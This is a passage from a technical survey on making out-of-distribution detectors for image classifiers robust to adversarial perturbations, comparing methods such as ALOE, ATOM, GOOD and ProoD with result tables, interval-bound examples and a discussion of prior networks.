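| Attacked normal images, no outliers | 87.2 | 66.7 | 71.8 | 41.3 |
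| Attacked normal images, unaltered outliers | 97.8 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 53.8 |
| ALOE | 98.3 | 91.3 | 83.7 | 61.2 |

Even the smallest change that an image file can record pushed the AUROC of Outlier Exposure far below 50%. ALOE did much better, and on CIFAR-10 it lost almost no performance on unaltered images. But the attack raised the share of outliers it missed on CIFAR-10 from 5.5% to 54.0%. At a limit of 4/255, again with ten steps, its AUROC under attack was 75.5% and it missed 82.5% of outliers.

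Adding ODIN at test time raised ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 under the 1/255 attack to 92.7%. That figure is less reliable because the attack targeted the network's plain confidence and did not account for ODIN's change to the input.

ALOE also makes it harder to trick the classifier into giving wrong labels. When Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 test images to cause such errors, with the same limit and number of steps, the classifier trained with ALOE had an accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 25.4% for an ordinary classifier. ALOE hardly changed accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 71.6%.

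They also prove that the error on attacked test outliers is at most the sum of three quantities: the lowest error any detector of the chosen type could reach, the error on attacked training data, and half of a measure of how differently detectors perform on training and test outliers. A detector trained to resist attacks therefore still needs suitable training outliers.

Researchers disagree on whether an altered normal image should count as normal. Chen and colleagues argue that it should, since a change too small to alter the content cannot move an image into another distribution. Hein and colleagues hoped that low confidence would expose such images as attacks, and counted it as a success when ACET separated some of them from unaltered ones. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) hold that an image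 stays normal if the change looks like camera noise, but that a highly atypical pattern arguably makes it an outlier. They attack only outliers, partly because protecting normal images usually lowers accuracy.

### A reject class and a different kind of limit

ATOM, the method from the study at the start of this section, also attacks only outliers. It gives the network a reject class and uses that class's probability as the detection score. During training, the attack alters half the outliers in each batch to lower their reject-class probability, using five steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The other half stay unaltered, which preserves performance on ordinary outliers. Like POEM, ATOM selects outliers that are hard for the current network.

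Chen and colleagues tested it with 40 steps at the same limit. They retrained ACET on web images instead of noise so that both methods learned from the same outliers. The figures are again AUROCs in per cent over six sets of real images, with only the outliers attacked.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 98.8 | 0.3 | 88.1 | 0.9 |
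| ACET on web images | 97.7 | 78.1 | 89.3 | 59.5 |
| ATOM with random outliers | 99.1 | 68.6 | 89.6 | 58.8 |
| ATOM without attacks in training | 99.3 | 1.2 | 92.6 | 0.8 |
| ATOM | 99.2 | 88.9 | 93.1 | 88.0 |

Training on hard outliers gave no protection on its own, but it made adversarial training far more effective. Chen and colleagues explain why with a simplified model in which the in-distribution data forms a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. An attacker who can change each coordinate by ε can move a point a distance of ε√d, so the boundary needs at least that much extra distance from the outliers. For a small colour image and a limit of 8/255, this is about 1.74. Unlike distant outliers, those just outside the cloud determine where such a boundary should lie.

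They also tried a less artificial attack, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and noise, to each outlier at five strengths and keeps whichever of the 75 versions the detector scores as most normal. On CIFAR-10, ATOM's miss rate rose from 1.7% to 25.3%, while Outlier Exposure's rose from 3.7% to 56.3%. On CIFAR-100, ATOM's miss rate rose from 32.3% to 93.2%. Protection against small changes to each pixel therefore did not reliably extend to larger, more natural changes.

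*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduces RATIO, which, like ALOE, attacks both the in-distribution images and the outliers during training. RATIO keeps each altered image within a set Euclidean distance of the original, whereas ALOE limits the change to each pixel. A distance of 1.0 allows a change of about 4.6/255 to every value of a small colour image, or a change from 0 to 1 in a single value.

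RATIO's training used a radius of 1.0 for outliers and either 0.25 or 0.5 for normal images. The detection test attacked only outliers, with a radius of 1.0, 100 steps and five random restarts. Robust accuracy is the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the network still labelled correctly under a separate set of four attacks designed to change the label, with a radius of 0.5. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10.

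| Training | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 1.6 | 96.2 | 0.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.5 | 8.7 | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| Attacked normal images only (0.25) | 92.7 | 42.0 | 94.0 | 65.0 |
| ACET on web images | 94.7 | 81.9 | 94.1 | 52.3 |
| RATIO (0.25) | 95.0 | 84.3 | 93.5 | 70.5 |

ACET attacks only outliers during training, but the trained network also withstood many attacks on normal images. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training on attacked outliers teaches the network to ignore misleading patterns wherever they occur. This may also be why RATIO was more robust on normal images than training that attacked normal images alone. RATIO's small advantage over ACET in attacked AUROC is less certain because ACET used a smaller network. The researchers could not train the larger network successfully with ACET, and on CIFAR-100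 ACET failed with both networks.

RATIO did train on CIFAR-100, but its performance suffered more. With the radius of 0.25 for normal images, its accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 81.5% for the ordinary network. Its AUROC was 86.9% on unaltered outliers, compared with 91.9% for Outlier Exposure, and only 54.5% on attacked outliers.

When Augustin and colleagues altered images to raise the confidence of robust networks, recognisable features of the target class, such as pointed ears for a cat, began to appear at a radius of about 1.0. They question whether it makes sense to demand robustness beyond that point. Their detection test uses the same radius, so a few of the altered outliers may have begun to resemble the class the network assigned to them.

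### Two defences that better attacks broke

Training for low confidence around outliers makes a network hard to attack, either because the confidence is low throughout the permitted region or because it is flat near the starting point and high a short distance away. The network is robust only in the first case. Gradient ascent can fail in both, because a flat area gives it no direction to follow, so a failed attack does not show which case holds.

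The attacker's choice of score can also weaken the attack. Chen and colleagues attacked ACET by maximising the uniform-target loss, whose gradient is zero when the class probabilities are equal. Successful training makes these probabilities nearly equal on outliers, so the attack can stall. A random starting point helps, but a single start may still land where the gradient is close to zero.

Meinke and colleagues designed an attack for such networks. It raises the detection score directly and combines several searches:

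- a gradient method with 500 steps and five random restarts, which adjusts its own step size
- a second gradient method with 200 steps, which halves its step whenever the confidence fails to rise and otherwise lengthens it by a tenth
- a random search that uses no gradients and may query the network 5,000 times

The second method searches from seven starting points: a version of the image with reduced contrast, three random points within the limit, and three copies of the image with a little noise added. For each outlier, the test keeps the highest confidence that any search found.

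Meinke and colleagues applied this attack, with changes limited to 0.01, to the ATOM and ACET networks that Chen and colleagues had released. Those networks had been trained against changes about three times as large (8/255). Each cell of the table gives the AUROC in per cent without the attack and then with it.

| Released network | Images from the other CIFAR set | House numbers | LSUN classrooms | Smoothed noise |
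|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 93.7 / 14.4 | 99.6 / 8.6 | 99.7 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 18.8 |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 91.2 / 80.5 | 95.3 / 87.6 | 98.9 / 95.0 | 99.9 / 98.3 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 64.3 / 0.2 | 93.6 / 0.2 | 97.5 / 9.3 | 98.5 / 15.0 |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 79.8 / 0.2 | 90.2 / 0.0 | 96.0 / 2.1 | 92.9 / 0.3 |

The CIFAR-10 ACET network was robust, but its accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary classifier. The other three networks had almost no robustness. ATOM's average AUROC under attack on CIFAR-100 was 88.0% in the original test, which allowed larger changes but used a less thorough search. The ACET networks here were trained on web images, so these results do not directly contradict Hein and colleagues' findings on noise.

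Meinke and colleagues also retrained both methods with the original code, using OpenImages as training outliers and 0.01 as the limit, and the pattern reversed. Under the same attack, the CIFAR-10 ACET network had an AUROC of 4.6% on house numbers, while the CIFAR-100 ATOM network kept 67.0%. But the ATOM network classified only 68.3% of normal images correctly, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary network, and at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, it also accepted 97.4% of the attacked house numbers. The same training method can evidently produce a robust network in one case and a fragile one in another, and an ordinary test may not reveal which. This is the main argument for proving an upper limit on confidence instead of searching for failures.

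### Attacking the detector from end to end

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of methods with perturbations limited to 8/255. They considered attacks on normal images, on outliers and on both.

One reason for earlier optimism was that some researchers had tested defences with attacks designed to change the class label, not the detection score. A change that makes a classifier label a dog as a cat may barely affect the detection score. OSAD, a defence that trains without outliers, had been tested this way. Its detection AUROC was 81.3% when the attack altered normal CIFAR-10 images to cause wrong labels, but 54.4% when the attack targeted the detection score.

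Azizmalayeri and colleagues also propose a defence, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD). It trains a GAN on features from an adversarially trained classifier instead of on images. The discriminator learns to reject both generated features and the features of real training outliers, and its output is the detection score. During training, the method attacks the normal images and the real outliers (photographs of food), but not the generated features, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator.

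The table gives AUROCs in per cent for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight sets of test outliers. Every attack had a limit of 8/255, with 100 steps against ATD and ATOM and ten against the other methods. HAT is a form of adversarial training that lowers a classifier's accuracy less than usual. It uses no outliers, and the study combined it with OpenMax, a detector that recalibrates the logits.

| Method | Clean | Attack on normal images | Attack on outliers | Attack on both |
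|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, distance between features | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| HAT with OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| ALOE, confidence | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

The best detector on clean images was also the easiest to fool when both normal images and outliers were attacked. ATOM did badly against attacks on normal images, as expected, since it never trains on them. ALOE did worse than HAT under the combined attack, even though HAT did not train on outliers. This result counts against training on outliers, but the choice of training outliers may partly explain it. ALOE's AUROC on clean images had been 98.3% with a varied web collection and a limit of 1/255, but it was 84.3% with food photographs and a limit of 8/255. The test sets also differed.

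ATD clearly outperformed the rest, even though it was tested with ten times as many attack steps as most of them. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 87.7% on clean images and 55.3% when both groups were attacked, again with 100 steps and a limit of 8/255.

Much of the protection comes from the robust features. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced them with the features of an ordinary classifier, the AUROC under the combined attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.3% to 2.9%. When they kept the robust features but trained the discriminator without attacks, the AUROC fell to 51.1%. In a variant that generated images instead of features, attacking the generated examples as well lowered the AUROC from 56.0% to 54.6%.

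A two-dimensional demonstration also showed that protecting against altered normal points can conflict with protecting against altered outliers. Attacking normal points during training pushed the boundary outwards, which left them room to move without crossing it. Attacking outliers pulled the boundary inwards and reduced that room. Where the two groups lie close together, a network cannot provide a wide margin for both.

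To check that ATD's robustness did not come merely from hidden gradients, the researchers tested it on images altered using other networks. These attacks took a single step with the same limit of 8/255 on both groups, and ATD's AUROC never fell below 86.5%. If a transferred attack had done better than the direct one, that would have suggested that the direct attack was failing for lack of a gradient, but none did. However, the direct attack started from only one random point. It left the CIFAR-100 version of ATOM with an AUROC of 72.8% when only outliers were changed, while Meinke and colleagues' combined attack reduced the released ATOM network to 15.0% or less with smaller changes. The two studies used different test outliers, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough that a more thorough search would probably lower ATD's scores too.

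## Proving an upper limit on confidence

A certified bound is a limit, calculated from the network's weights, that the confidence cannot exceed under any permitted change to the input. It covers attacks that nobody has tried, whereas a failed attack does not prove that others would fail. If the best attack found on an outlier raises the confidence to 20% and the bound is 28%, the highest possible confidence is between 20% and 28%.

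To get a guaranteed AUROC for a whole test set, researchers replace each outlier's confidence with its certified upper bound and compute the AUROC as usual. The true worst-case AUROC lies between this value and the AUROC measured under attack.

Two tests of the same CIFAR-10 classifier show why a proven limit matters. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained the network and attacked it with altered CIFAR-100 images, which lowered its AUROC to 48.2%. Meinke and colleagues later attacked the released network with their own combination of searches, which lowered the AUROC only to 63.9%. The guaranteed AUROC was almost the same in both tests, at 42.3% and 42.5%, and differed only because the second test used a sample of the images.

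### Interval bound propagation

The usual way to calculate such a bound for these networks is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network, layer by layer. To find a unit's upper limit, it multiplies positive weights by the upper limits of their inputs and negative weights by the lower limits. For the lower limit it does the reverse:

$$\overline{z}_{\text{new}} = \sigma(W_+\,\overline{z} + W_-\,\underline{z} + b), \qquad \underline{z}_{\text{new}} = \sigma(W_+\,\underline{z} + W_-\,\overline{z} + b)$$

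Here $W_+$ and $W_-$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight matrix, b is the bias and σ is the ReLU. The last layer has no ReLU.

An example network has two inputs, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Its two hidden units are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, and its output is $g = 2h_1 - h_2$.

| Quantity | Original value | Lower limit | Upper limit |
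|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| $h_1$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| $h_2$ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| $g$ | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

The upper limit of g is 2 × 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1. If g is the logit of a discriminator, the in-distribution probability is $1/(1+e^{-g})$. This probability is 33.2% for the original input, and no permitted change can raise it above 47.5%.

The true maximum is lower. An attacker does best by moving the inputs to 0.6 and 0.3, which gives g = −0.3 and a probability of 42.6%. The bound is loose because it combines the highest $h_1$, which needs $x_1 = 0.6$, with the lowest $h_2$, which needs $x_1 = 0.4$. These errors build up across layers, so the bound for an ordinary deep network is usually too loose to be useful. But the bound is a simple function of the weights, so gradient descent can train a network to make it tight.

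### Certifying the whole classifier

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein's method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), applies interval bounds to the classifier itself. The probability of class k is $1/\sum_l e^{-(f_k - f_l)}$, so upper limits on the differences between logits give an upper limit on confidence. If no two logits of a ten-class network differ by more than 1 anywhere in the permitted region, its confidence there is at most $1/(1 + 9e^{-1})$, or 23.2%.

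The outlier loss is $\log(1 + a^2/2)$, where $a$ is the largest upper limit on any difference between logits. Early in training, $a$ can be very large, and the logarithm keeps the outlier loss from dominating the classification loss. At $a = 1{,}000$, the loss is about 13.1, compared with 500,000 for $a^2/2$ alone. When $a$ is small, the loss is close to $a^2/2$, and minimizing it draws the logits together across the whole region.

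Training can still fail if the full loss applies from the start, because the network learns to give every class equal probability on every input, including normal images, and does not recover. For CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore started from a network they had already trained on unaltered outliers. They then trained it for 900 epochs, gradually raising the permitted change to 0.01 by epoch 204 and the weight of the outlier loss to 1 by epoch 298.

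The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after filtering. A network can guarantee low confidence around a picture of a truck only by being unsure about all trucks. A variant of GOOD avoids this by applying the certified loss only to the outliers in each batch with the lowest values of that loss, such as the lowest 80%. For the rest, it penalises only the logit differences at the unaltered image. On CIFAR-100 images, applying the certified loss to every outlier gave a clean AUROC of 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for an ordinary network, and a guaranteed AUROC of 54.2%. The 80% variant had a clean AUROC of 85.6% and a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3%.

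GOOD did best where the normal data looked least like the outliers. With house numbers as normal data and CIFAR-10 images as outliers, the fully certified network had a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% for changes of up to 0.03, and an accuracy of 96.3%.

Low confidence was much harder to certify when a digit classifier was given handwritten letters. The classifier was trained without letters, yet it separated unaltered ones from digits with an AUROC of 99.0%. Its mean confidence on letters was 27.1%, compared with 87.9% for Outlier Exposure. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, however, the mean certified upper bound on confidence was 99.2%, and the guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3%. The AUROC under attack was 53.8%, so the true worst case lies somewhere between 3.3% and 53.8%. A perfect score is impossible because some handwritten letters, such as "l", are indistinguishable from digits.

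GOOD's main drawback is its accuracy, which was only about 90% on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95% for a standard ResNet-18. An ordinary network with GOOD's architecture also scored 90.1%, so the loss comes from the architecture, which has to be fairly shallow to keep the bounds tight. The number of logit differences also grows with the square of the number of classes. When Meinke and colleagues trained GOOD on CIFAR-100 with the CIFAR-10 settings, its accuracy stayed below 25%.

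### Low confidence far from the data

An earlier method instead builds the mixture formula for the ideal prediction, $q\,c_k + (1-q)/K$, into the network's output. Even if the classifier is certain of its label, the confidence cannot exceed $q + (1-q)/K$, so an upper limit on $q$ also limits confidence.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, calculate q from two density models, one for normal data and one for training outliers. Each is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. Their method, CCU (Certified Certain Uncertainty), trains the classifier and both density models together, and keeps every Gaussian in the outlier model at least twice as wide as the widest Gaussian in the model of normal data.

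The guarantee comes from the difference in the Gaussians' widths. Suppose each mixture is a single one-dimensional Gaussian with the same centre, and the standard deviation is 1 for normal data and 2 for outliers. At the centre, the density for normal data is twice the density for outliers. With equal weights, q is 2/3, and the confidence of a ten-class classifier can reach 70%. At a distance of 4, the density ratio is 0.005, and the limit is 10.4%. The narrower density vanishes faster, so the confidence tends to 1/K in every direction, even if the underlying classifier is a ReLU network that becomes more certain with distance. The theorem also gives a distance beyond which the confidence must be within a chosen margin of 1/K.

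CCU can also prove a limit on confidence for a whole ball around a point. It uses the normal density at the smallest possible distance and the outlier density at the largest. For a point at distance 5 and a ball of radius 1, these distances are 4 and 6, and the limit is 15.1%. The highest confidence in the ball is 10.4%, so this bound is loose too.

Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest ball around each in which a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with CCU had a confidence of at most 11%. They then attacked other networks within the same balls. The AUROC fell to 0.0% for Outlier Exposure and stayed at 99.9% for ACET, which trains against attacks but has no guarantee. CCU had an AUROC of 100%. Its accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 94.4% for an ordinary network. Without attacks, its AUROC was 98.2% on house numbers and 94.2% on CIFAR-100 images, both about a point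 below Outlier Exposure.

The guarantee does not cover outliers that resemble the normal data, because Gaussian mixtures are too crude to separate two collections of photographs. It also becomes weak when converted to a limit on how much each pixel can change. CCU measures distance relative to how much the training images vary in each direction, so the same change in pixel values can count up to 1,000 times as much in one direction as in another. When Bitterwolf and colleagues converted the guarantee to cover changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, even the upper bounds on confidence for uniform noise exceeded the highest confidence on any normal test image.

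### A certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

ProoD, from Meinke and colleagues, keeps the mixture formula but gets q from a small neural discriminator with interval bounds. Let $c_y(x')$ be the probability that the classifier gives class y. Since it is at most 1,

$$\max_{x'} \Big[q(x')\,c_y(x') + \frac{1-q(x')}{K}\Big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{x'} q(x')$$

where x′ runs over all permitted versions of the image. If interval bounds cap q at 0.2 and there are ten classes, the confidence is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. An attacker may have complete control over the classifier's answer and still cannot exceed this. The proof needs a limit on only one output, for any number of classes, and the classifier can be any network.

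The discriminator has five layers with trainable weights. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{in}}\big[\log(1+e^{-g(x)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{out}}\big[\log(1+e^{\bar g(z)})\big]$$

where g is its logit and $\bar g(z)$ is the certified upper limit of g around the outlier z. Normal images enter unaltered, since the method does not try to protect them.

Meinke and colleagues train the discriminator first and then freeze it, because certified training needs a long schedule with a slow increase in the permitted change (they used 1,000 epochs on CIFAR), which does not suit an ordinary classifier. Freezing also protects the guarantee. If the second stage could adjust the discriminator, training would raise q to increase confidence on normal images, and the result would drift towards plain Outlier Exposure. In the second stage, the classifier trains with the uniform-target loss on the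 combined output, so it adapts to the fixed q. Attaching the discriminator to a finished Outlier Exposure network also works, but the guarantees are slightly weaker on CIFAR-10 and 7 to 12 points weaker on the animal photographs described below.

Between the two stages, Meinke and colleagues add an offset to the discriminator's logit. The discriminator is trained as if worst-case outliers were as common as normal images, so it gives many normal images a low q, which hurts ordinary detection. An offset of 3 multiplies the odds that an input is normal by $e^3$, about 20, as if outliers were 20 times rarer. This also weakens the bounds. If an outlier's q was capped at 0.2, its maximum odds rise from 0.25 to 5.0, which raises the cap on q to 0.83 and the cap on confidence from 28% to 85%. They tried offsets from 0 to 6 and, among those that beat Outlier Exposure at detecting held-out images from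 the training outlier source, chose the one with the best guaranteed AUROC.

Finally, ProoD forces all weights in the discriminator's output layer to be negative, which removes the overconfidence that the ReLU theorem predicts far from the data. The last hidden layer consists of ReLU units, so its outputs cannot be negative. Far out along a ray, each output is a linear function of distance and must therefore grow or stay constant. If at least one grows, its negative weight drives g towards minus infinity, q towards zero and the confidence towards 1/K. For example, if two hidden outputs are 2 and 3 and their weights are −1 and −0.5, they contribute −3.5 to the logit, and −35 once both have grown tenfold.

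The theorem does not cover directions in which all the hidden outputs stay constant. Meinke and colleagues searched for such directions by gradient descent and found none in 100 attempts. GOOD has no comparable theorem, although its confidence also stayed low in the distant regions they examined.

### The three methods compared

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. Where training used outliers, they came from 80 Million Tiny Images. The CCU figures come from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who used GOOD's architecture, and the other figures come from Meinke and colleagues. Each cell for an outlier set gives the clean, guaranteed and attacked AUROC as percentages.

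| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 images | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.0 | 90.0 / 0 / 0.6 | 93.8 / 0 / 0.1 |
| Outlier Exposure | 95.5 | 96.1 / 0 / 6.0 | 99.2 / 0 / 0.4 |
| CCU | 91.6 | 93.0 / 0 / 23.3 | 97.1 / 0 / 14.8 |
| GOOD, 80% certified | 90.1 | 87.2 / 42.5 / 63.9 | 94.2 / 37.5 / 67.4 |
| GOOD, fully certified | 90.1 | 70.7 / 54.5 / 55.0 | 74.9 / 56.3 / 56.6 |
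| ProoD | 95.5 | 96.0 / 41.9 / 43.9 | 99.5 / 48.8 / 49.4 |

ProoD is the best overall choice of the three because it matches Outlier Exposure in accuracy and clean detection and adds a guarantee. Its guaranteed and attacked figures are within two points of each other, so neither a stronger attack nor a tighter proof could change them much.

The guarantee itself is modest. An AUROC of 41.9% is a real improvement on zero, but it is worse than guessing would achieve.

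ProoD's guarantee disappears at a practical threshold. Meinke and colleagues also trained ProoD with OpenImages as outliers and set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images. The network missed 9.1% of unaltered house numbers and all of them under attack, and its certified miss rate was also 100%. The discriminator alone had a certified miss rate of 84.9%, but it missed 76.9% of house numbers even without an attack. The researchers acknowledge that no current method gives useful guarantees at this threshold.

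ProoD's results on other datasets, again with OpenImages or similar collections as outliers, varied widely. With CIFAR-100 as normal data, its accuracy was 77.2%, but its guaranteed AUROC was only 17.3% on CIFAR-10 images and 19.7% on house numbers. On full-size ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animal, its accuracy was 97.3%, and its guaranteed AUROC was 57.5% on flowers and 65.7% on cars. Flowers may be harder because many of the insect photographs also show flowers.

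### Larger and different changes

Each certificate covers one image and one kind of change. No theorem guarantees that a new outlier will have a low bound, although in these tests the networks also had low bounds on outlier sets they had not trained on. Some bounds are also too loose to be informative. For uniform noise, the OpenImages version of ProoD had a guaranteed AUROC of 35.0% and an AUROC of 94.7% under attack.

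The guarantees weaken gradually as the permitted change grows. When Meinke and colleagues recalculated this network's bounds for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, about three times the limit used in training, the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 images fell from 46.1% to 39.2%. A rotation or a change in lighting can alter many pixels by far more than 8/255, and the bounds do not cover such changes.

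Randomised smoothing instead certifies changes up to a given total Euclidean length. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and classifies each one. The smoothed probability of a class is the share of copies that receive that label. Most work on smoothing aims to prove that the top label stays the same, as in the certificate that *Position* (2025) describes. Such a proof doesn't help with outliers, since a classifier that labels a house number "truck" throughout the region would pass.

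Smoothing can also limit a probability from above. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the bound for any classifier. If a class has smoothed probability p, the noise has standard deviation σ and the change has length at most r, then the new probability is at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With p = 0.15, σ = 0.12 and r = 0.06, the limit is 29.6%. However, changing every value of a small colour image by 0.01 is a change of length 0.55, for which the limit is 99.98%. A smoothing certificate at this noise level therefore cannot replace ProoD's.

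*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) derives a simpler bound that applies only when p is above one half, but a good detector gives outliers a lower p. The paper assigns a score of 0 to every image with p below one half, so an outlier can count as detected without any proved limit. Its guaranteed AUROCs for Euclidean changes, such as 97.2% for ATOM on CIFAR-10, are therefore not guarantees in the same sense as ProoD's.

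Two recent papers certify the performance of detectors rather than an upper limit on confidence. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) introduces a test based on the distance to the nearest training example in feature space. The test is guaranteed to detect adversarial examples only if the change exceeds a minimum size. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) certifies the false-alarm rate of a detector that keeps learning from incoming data. In its stress test, an attacker moved outliers towards normal examples in feature space. The false-alarm rate stayed at about 5%, as certified, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

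### Altered normal images

None of the three methods guarantees anything about altered normal images. When Franco and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images by up to 2/255 to cause wrong labels, ProoD's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 2.7%.

DISTRO adds noise to each image and uses a diffusion model to remove it before passing the image to ProoD's classifier. Accuracy under the same attack rose to 73.3%. When the attack changed only outliers, by up to 0.01 per pixel, the average AUROC rose from 64.2% to 83.2%. The guaranteed AUROC stayed at about 59.5% because the certified discriminator was the same. The gain is therefore only empirical, and it may be overstated because the random noise makes standard attacks less effective.

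In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attack both normal images and outliers. Their defence, ROSS, takes the median detection score over many noisy copies of an image and adds a bonus for inputs that score well with little variation across the copies. They report gains of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods, but they describe the resistance to attack as empirical, so a stronger attack could still break the defence.

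## Costs and limits of asking for low confidence

### Ambiguous or unfamiliar inputs

A flat prediction can mean that an image might belong to several known classes or that it belongs to none of them. If a photograph is too blurred to tell a cat from a dog, a sharper photograph would help. If it shows an animal that the classifier never learned, the operator may need to collect new training data. The uniform-target loss does not help to tell these cases apart, as the example of the euro coins and poker chips showed.

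Ordinary classifiers have this problem too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested several on ImageNet photographs that show objects from more than one class. Scores based on the logits separated these in-distribution photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. *Position* makes the same criticism of predictive uncertainty in general.

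Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, proposed a network that represents the two cases differently. Instead of a single prediction, a prior network outputs a distribution over possible predictions. They use the Dirichlet distribution, whose density at a vector of class probabilities μ is proportional to

$$\prod_{c=1}^{K}\mu_c^{\alpha_c-1}, \qquad \alpha_c = e^{f_c}$$

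The average prediction for class c is $\alpha_c$ divided by the sum of all the α's, which is the ordinary softmax output. The sum itself controls how tightly the distribution gathers around that average. Softmax cancels the sum, so cross-entropy leaves it free. (Its logarithm is minus the energy.)

The training loss is the KL divergence from a target distribution to the network's output. For a labelled image, the target peaks sharply near the correct class. For a training outlier, every α in the target is 1, which makes all predictions equally likely.

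Two quantities can then serve as detection scores. Differential entropy is highest when the distribution is flat. Mutual information, like the measure Mukhoti and colleagues used for ensembles, is high when the possible predictions disagree. The table gives both for three classes.

| Case | α for each class | Average prediction | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear normal image | 97, 1, 1 | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | −7.2 |
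| Ambiguous normal image, as intended | 33, 33, 33 | 33% each | 0.01 | −3.4 |
| Outlier | 1, 1, 1 | 33% each | 0.27 | −0.7 |
| Ambiguous normal image, best output under the loss | 0.22, 0.22, 0.22 | 33% each | 0.66 | −4.1 |

The last row shows a flaw in the method. Suppose images of a certain kind carry each of the three labels equally often. Each image's target has α values of 97, 1 and 1 in some order. The single distribution with the lowest average loss over these targets has an α of about 0.22 for every class. Most of its density lies near the three corners, where one class has almost all the probability. Mutual information therefore ranks the ambiguous image as more unusual than the outlier, although differential entropy still ranks them correctly.

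Malinin and Gales's results fit this calculation. They added strong noise to handwritten digits in training and testing to make them ambiguous, and used handwritten characters from other alphabets as test outliers. Detecting these outliers by an ordinary network's entropy gave an AUROC of 58.4%. The prior network reached 99.8% with differential entropy but only 22.3% with mutual information, far worse than guessing. *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) swaps the two distributions in the divergence. In the example above, the best output then becomes the average of the three targets, 33 for every class, as intended.

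Differential entropy helped much less on CIFAR-10, where the classes are distinct. With CIFAR-100 images as training outliers, the prior network's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 94.3% using entropy and 94.6% using differential entropy, compared with 88.7% for the entropy of an ordinary network, so almost all of the improvement came from training on outliers. Prior networks can help when classes overlap, but they depend on the choice of training outliers as much as Outlier Exposure does. Estimating the in-distribution probability q separately is a simpler way to distinguish class overlap from out-of-distribution inputs.

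Ensembles and other Bayesian methods don't need outliers for training, because they measure the disagreement between several networks that fit the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that this disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even though outliers don't become rarer. In its three-class experiment, detection got worse with more training data.

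### Known classes that look different

Training a network to be unsure about a broad collection of images may also make it unsure about known classes in unfamiliar conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without Outlier Exposure, three times each. The outliers were TIN-597, a set of photographs from 597 ImageNet classes used in OpenOOD v1.5. The outlier loss had a weight of 0.5.

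The shifted test images came from STL-10 and CINIC-10, two other photograph collections that share CIFAR-10's classes (only nine of them for STL-10), and from CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and noise, to CIFAR-10 images. Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy on these datasets by more than 10%, and also lowered it on ordinary test images. It improved detection of new classes on most of six outlier sets, but not on MNIST.

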